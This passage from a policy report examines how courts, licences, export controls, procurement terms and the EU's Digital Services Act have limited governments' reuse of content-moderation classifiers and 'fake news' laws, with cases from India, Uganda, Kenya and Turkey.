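Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to elections and free expression, among other subjects. In principle, a request could cover the posts, their scores and the thresholds in force. Researchers could then compare how the system treats government supporters and opponents, which a cryptographic proof can't show. Platforms have not always cooperated even with simpler requests. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public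 data.

These duties fall on platforms, so an interior ministry that downloaded CoPE and ran it on scraped posts would not have to report anything to the database.

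## Which laws and institutional rules have stopped repurposing?

The EU's reporting duties don't cover an interior ministry that runs its own classifier, but a court can still strike down the legal power the ministry uses to act on flagged content. Courts in India, Uganda and Kenya have struck down such powers since 2023, using reasoning close to a standard test in international human-rights law.

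### The human-rights test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most states, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. Under its Article 19, a government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions:

- Set by law: a published law defines the forbidden conduct clearly enough for people to know what they may say, and for officials to know where their power ends.
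- Legitimate aim: the restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- Necessary and proportionate: the restriction works, no milder measure would do, and the damage to speech isn't excessive.

Protecting the truth is not one of the listed aims, so a government may not punish a lie only because it is false. It may punish one because it is likely to start a riot.

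In March 2017 four international monitors of free expression applied this test to "fake news". They came from the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (Vargas Penagos, 2017). In a passage the Carter Center quotes, they concluded that general bans based on vague ideas such as "false news" break international standards and "should be abolished". They also expressed concern about platforms' automated removal systems that lack transparency and due process (OSCE, *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and “Fake News”, Disinformation and Propaganda*, 2017). The declaration is not legally binding, but judges and lawyers can cite it.

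Section 22 of Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 covered anyone who intentionally published "false, misleading or fictitious data" and intended others to consider it authentic. allAfrica's *Kenya* gives the penalty as a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both.

The clause is a published law, but it doesn't define "misleading". The term could cover an accurate hospital death toll that leaves out the previous year's figure. The mention of intent also protects reporters less than it seems to, because every reporter publishes intentionally and wants readers to believe the story. An honest mistake could therefore fit the offence as well as a deliberate hoax.

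Another paragraph of the section refers to aims that the treaty recognises, concerning violence, hatred and other people's reputations. But the offence does not require harm, and the reputation at stake could be a minister's.

The clause is weakest on necessity. A correction or a civil claim would deal with most false posts. Parliament could have addressed the invented notice about polling day in the first section by banning knowingly false statements about when and where to vote. That offence would be much harder to use against a reporter investigating a hospital.

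### India's fact-check unit

In April 2023, India's government amended its rules to require online platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about "any business of the Central Government" that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". Under Rule 7, a platform that failed to comply would lose its legal immunity for users' posts (Supreme Court of India, *Editors Guild of India v Union of India*, 2024).

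The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. The government promised not to set up the unit while the case continued, and extended that promise 11 times.

The two judges disagreed on 31 January 2024. Justice G.S. Patel found the whole amendment unconstitutional. He reasoned that platforms would remove doubtful posts to protect their immunity, leaving the government as "the final arbiter" of whether anyone could publish an opposing view. Justice Neela Gokhale thought the challenge was premature because it rested on fears of misuse, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*.

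Gokhale upheld the rule only with four safeguards. A platform would need only to add a disclaimer. The rule would apply only to malicious falsehood, and only on grounds the constitution already allowed for restricting speech. Any blocking would have to follow the 2009 procedure. These limits would have removed much of the danger, but they came from assurances the government's lawyer gave in court, and none of them was in the rule.

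Justice A.S. Chandurkar, whom the chief justice assigned to break the tie, declined on 11 March to suspend the rule in the meantime, noting that the unit did not yet exist. Nine days later, with a general election approaching, the government designated the Press Information Bureau's fact-check unit under the rule. The Supreme Court suspended the designation the next day, without ruling on whether the amendment was constitutional.

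In September 2024 Chandurkar sided with Patel. His opinion, the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024), gives several reasons that bear directly on repurposing:

- India's constitution lists eight grounds for restricting speech, including public order and defamation, and falsehood isn't one of them. Free speech brings no separate "right to the truth" that the state must enforce.
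- The government would be judging claims about itself. The chance to go to court afterwards was not an adequate safeguard.
- Nothing in the rule defined "fake", "false" or "misleading", or explained how the unit would identify such material.
- On other subjects, the rule concerned users who knowingly spread falsehoods. On central government business, a platform would lose its immunity whatever the user knew.
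- A newspaper could print a statement that a platform would have to avoid hosting.

He also held that the government had in effect made a new law under a power meant for making detailed rules. He refused to save the amendment by narrowing it to facts or relying on the government's promises to spare satire, because a court must judge a power as written. That last point matters most for repurposing, since a later government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promises.

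The Bombay High Court's formal order in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024) followed on 26 September and struck down the amendment. The rule had also failed the proportionality test. The petitioners objected to a system in which a platform risked losing its immunity by disagreeing with the Press Information Bureau about a story. They had no objection to the Bureau offering its view as one among several.

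The government appealed, and on 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the judgment (Bawa, 2026, *'Important Issue'*). It sent the appeal to three judges and said it would lay down principles for curbing misinformation. The Wire's *Apex Court Urges Balance* reports that when the petitioners asked who decides what is fake, the government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake". A press office could use the same standard to label posts about its own ministry.

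The Bombay judgment stopped a powerful labelling scheme before it labelled anything. But a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the court should have looked beyond the government's power to decide what is false. Officials still threaten platforms' immunity through the Section 79 notices that Singh describes, which supports at least part of that criticism.

### Uganda and Kenya

Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down a broader offence on 10 January 2023. Section 25 of the Computer Misuse Act of 2011 had made it a crime to use electronic communication repeatedly to disturb anyone's "peace, quiet or right of privacy" without a legitimate purpose, according to JURIST's *Uganda constitutional court declares controversial section of communications law void* (2023). The offence didn't depend on falsehood, so repeated true complaints about an official could qualify. Rights groups said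 the authorities had repeatedly used it against journalists and activists, as International IDEA's *Uganda* (2023) notes.

The judges unanimously struck down Section 25 of Uganda's Computer Misuse Act. According to ASF's *Andrew Karamgi & Robert Shaka v. Attorney General*, they found that it did not specify what counted as offensive communication and was not justifiable in a free and democratic society. Kakuru Advocates' *Annulment Of Section 25 Of The Computer Misuse Act No.2 Of 2011* adds that the lead judgment relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights as well as Uganda's constitution.

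The petitioners had filed their case in 2016. By the time they won, Parliament had passed the Computer Misuse (Amendment) Act 2022, which created new speech offences. Three more petitions followed, and in March 2026 the same court annulled that act too, in a judgment led by Mulyagonja (*Computer Misuse Act Petition Judgment*, 2026). The judges found key sections vague and open to abuse (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026). They also held that Parliament had passed the act without confirming that enough members were present (Plus News, *Court castrates Computer Misuse Act*). A government can fix the attendance problem by holding another vote, so the findings on vagueness give more lasting protection.

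According to CIPESA (2026), an African internet policy group, the second victory came two months after a general election during which the government shut down the internet for five days. A court can annul a speech offence too late to help critics during an election, when they most need to speak.

Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down sections 22 and 23 of the country's cyber law on 6 March 2026. Section 23, a related offence, carried up to ten years in prison. The judges called the two offences "akin to unguided missiles" that were likely to catch innocent people, according to CPJ's *Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law* (2026). CPJ says powerful people had widely misused them to suppress unfavourable reporting.

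The Bloggers Association of Kenya had challenged 26 provisions of the act, and the court upheld the others. One of these, section 27, punishes "cyber harassment", including a message that "detrimentally affects" the person who receives it. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of 20 million shillings, according to *Kenya* by ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that took part in the case. Police have used section 27 to arrest journalists several times, so prosecutors who can no longer use the false-news offences may still be able to bring a charge with a harsher penalty.

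The ruling isn't final either. Kenya's director of public prosecutions has appealed, arguing that it left a legal vacuum. In July the Supreme Court gave the speaker of the National Assembly extra time to appeal as well, in a decision that dealt only with the missed deadline (*The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya*, 2026).

Also in July, Kenya's High Court struck down a 2025 amendment that let a state committee order internet providers to block websites without asking a judge. The power's official purposes included fighting terrorism and child sexual exploitation. Justice Patricia Nyaundi called this kind of prior restraint "the most severe form of censorship" (Gichigi, 2026, *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act*). According to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act*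 (2026), the court found that the state had not shown that the power was clear, reasonable and justified. Like Chandurkar, the judge refused to assume safeguards that weren't in the text.

In September the committee, prosecutors and police issued a guide to what investigators must prove for each cybercrime. The guide could prevent some bad arrests, but Ngugi (2026) cautions in *How Courts Are Narrowing the CMCA's Reach Against Journalists* that journalists can still face charges under other parts of the law.

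### Where a court did not help

Turkey's main opposition party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the 2022 disinformation offence. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, had already advised that the draft was neither necessary nor proportionate. In November 2023 the court upheld the offence by a majority, and prosecutors have continued to use it against journalists.

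| Country | Power | Year made | Court's decision | Used before the ruling? | What officials could still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Government fact-check unit | 2023 | Struck down in 2024, under appeal | No | Section 79 notices |
| Uganda | Offensive communication | 2011 | Struck down in 2023 | Yes | The 2022 amendment, until 2026 |
| Kenya | False publication | 2018 | Struck down in 2026, under appeal | Yes | Cyber-harassment offence |
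| Turkey | Public disinformation | 2022 | Upheld in 2023 | Yes | The offence itself |

The Turkish law's wording probably helped the government in court. It requires a motive and a risk to public peace, both missing from Kenya's section 22, so it looks like a stronger safeguard than it has been in practice. The president also appoints 12 of the court's 15 members, but that can't fully explain the outcome, because the same court restored access to Wikipedia in 2019.

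Another problem was that other Turkish courts did not always obey the Constitutional Court. In October 2023 it ruled in favour of Can Atalay, a jailed opposition politician who had won a seat in parliament. Turkey's top appeals court refused to comply and filed a criminal complaint against the judges who had supported him. In India, by contrast, the government complied when the Supreme Court suspended its fact-checking unit.

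Unlike the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the challengers in the successful cases could attack a published text, so they didn't have to prove that a particular official had caused the removal of a particular post. Kamra won before the unit had flagged anyone. The same approach would have been little use against the private emails and phone calls in *Murthy*.

### Rules on the tools themselves

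A ministry may still have the software after a court annuls a law. Several kinds of rules are meant to control who gets a classifier and how they use it.

| Rule | Who can enforce it | Can a hostile government undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use-restricting licence | The copyright owner, through a court | It can't rewrite a foreign licence, but it can ignore one at home |
| Export control | The exporting country | No, though it can buy elsewhere or build its own |
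| Procurement terms | The buyer and vendor, sometimes auditors or a data regulator | Yes, if it is the buyer or can change procurement law |
| Independent labellers | The labellers, by refusing, and the platform that pays them | It can replace, license or prosecute them |
| Notice and appeal | Affected users, through a regulator or court | Yes, by changing the law or making orders secret |

CoPE's developers proposed a licence from the OpenRAIL family, which lets anyone use and modify a model but bans listed uses and requires every later copy to carry the same bans. The standard terms for some well-known models prohibit certain law-enforcement uses, such as profiling people's writing to predict crime. They don't mention political censorship, so CoPE's owner would need to add a ban on it. They also prohibit breaking the applicable law, but this doesn't stop censorship that a government has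 made legal.

Enforcing the licence is the bigger difficulty. The owner would have to discover that a security service was running CoPE on a private server, then sue a foreign state that may have legal immunity abroad and be favoured by its own courts. A licence is more useful against a commercial vendor in a country with working courts, since the vendor has assets and customers to lose. But even a careful vendor could switch to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released under the Apache 2.0 licence, with no list of banned political uses.

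Export controls have more force because officials can punish the seller. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted the supply of American technology to Sandvine, whose network equipment Egypt had used for monitoring and censorship. The restriction, which Egypt had no power to repeal, changed the company's behaviour. By the time the department lifted it that October, Sandvine had left 32 countries and was leaving another 24.

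Export controls are harder to apply to text classifiers than to network equipment. EU export rules cover surveillance products "specially designed" for covert monitoring, and a program that sorts public posts for a newsroom hardly fits that description. American export rules generally exempt published software, so a ministry can download open model weights without anyone applying for a licence. Russia's GRFC relied heavily on domestic suppliers, and the contractor for the FSB's PAUK project planned to use Llama 2, which anyone could download.

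Procurement terms can be more precise. Suppose an electoral commission rents a hoax detector for the six weeks before a vote. The contract could limit the detector to claims about how, when and where to vote, ban the vendor from reusing the flags, and require both sides to delete them a month after the result. A later government could rewrite the contract, but it couldn't search the deleted flags. This protection depends on somebody checking that both sides deleted them.

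Deletion can also destroy evidence of abuse. The commission could keep monthly totals and leave a sealed sample with an outside auditor. Without an outside auditor, only the buyer and vendor can enforce the contract, and both may be happy to ignore it. The British unit's internal limits have the same weakness, since the ministers who benefit from them could rewrite them.

If a platform's labels come from fact-checkers whom the ministry doesn't appoint or pay, the government isn't judging claims about itself, which was the problem Chandurkar identified. But a platform can drop its fact-checkers, as Meta did in the United States, and a government can pursue them. After police in India arrested the fact-checker Mohammed Zubair in 2022, his independence depended on a court as well as on his own willingness to continue. The state of Uttar Pradesh asked the Supreme Court to stop him tweeting while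 on bail. The Court refused because such a gag would chill free speech, and Chandurkar's opinion cites that reasoning.

Notice and appeal help with all the other rules, because people can't challenge a removal they don't know about. A government could therefore weaken appeals by no longer sending notices, even if it kept the right to appeal. The petitioners in Bombay objected that the fact-check unit did not have to hear the person affected or give reasons. India's older blocking procedure has more safeguards, but it requires officials to keep requests confidential.

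### The dispute over the EU's platform law

Kenya's section 22 put the legal risk on speakers, whereas India's 2023 rule put it on platforms. A prosecution can ruin someone's life, but it usually produces a charge, a hearing and a judgment that others can criticise. A duty on platforms sends nobody to jail, but it can lead them to remove thousands of posts without a hearing.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also puts duties on platforms, but it differs from the Indian rule in giving the European Commission no power to declare a statement false. Other EU laws and national laws define illegal content, and a false statement is often legal. Users can complain to the platform about a removal and then take the dispute to an outside body. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, civic discourse and free expression. The maximum fine is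 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Critics say this is enough to make platforms censor lawful speech. In July 2025, the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published a staff report that described a Commission workshop for platforms. According to the report, one exercise treated the comment "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In a second report, in February 2026, the committee accused the Commission of pressing platforms for years to tighten rules they apply worldwide.

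The critics' argument has some merit. "Civic discourse" is vague, and the threat of a huge fine raises *L*, the cost of leaving a post up in the earlier formula. The Commission is also a political body. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the law, wrote to Elon Musk about Musk's duties under it shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with its president. Even so, a regulator shouldn't send a warning that looks like an attempt to influence an interview with a candidate.

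The Commission replies that nothing in the DSA requires platforms to remove lawful content, and that platforms make more than 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU on their own initiative under their own rules. The first point is correct, but the figure is weaker evidence because the critics object that pressure from regulators shapes those rules.

The Commission's enforcement better supports its claim to leave lawful speech alone. Its December 2025 fine against X was for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and obstructing researchers, and didn't require X to delete any opinions. X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court. In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to contest removals, because users couldn't properly explain their appeals or attach evidence. If the Commission penalises that fault,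 it will raise *W*, the cost of removing lawful posts. But a separate part of the X investigation covers how well the company counters manipulated information, and a fine over that would be a harder test of the Commission's claim.

No single member state can repeal the DSA, but a hostile government in any of them could pass a new speech offence and send platforms removal orders based on it. EU judges could eventually overrule such a law if it broke EU rights, probably after months or years of removals.

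In January 2026, Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a bill to implement the DSA that would have let officials order the blocking of illegal content. He objected that people answerable to the government would control what citizens could say online. The government replied that the veto left users unprotected. It was at least partly right, because the bill would also have given a national regulator the powers it needed to handle users' complaints against platforms.
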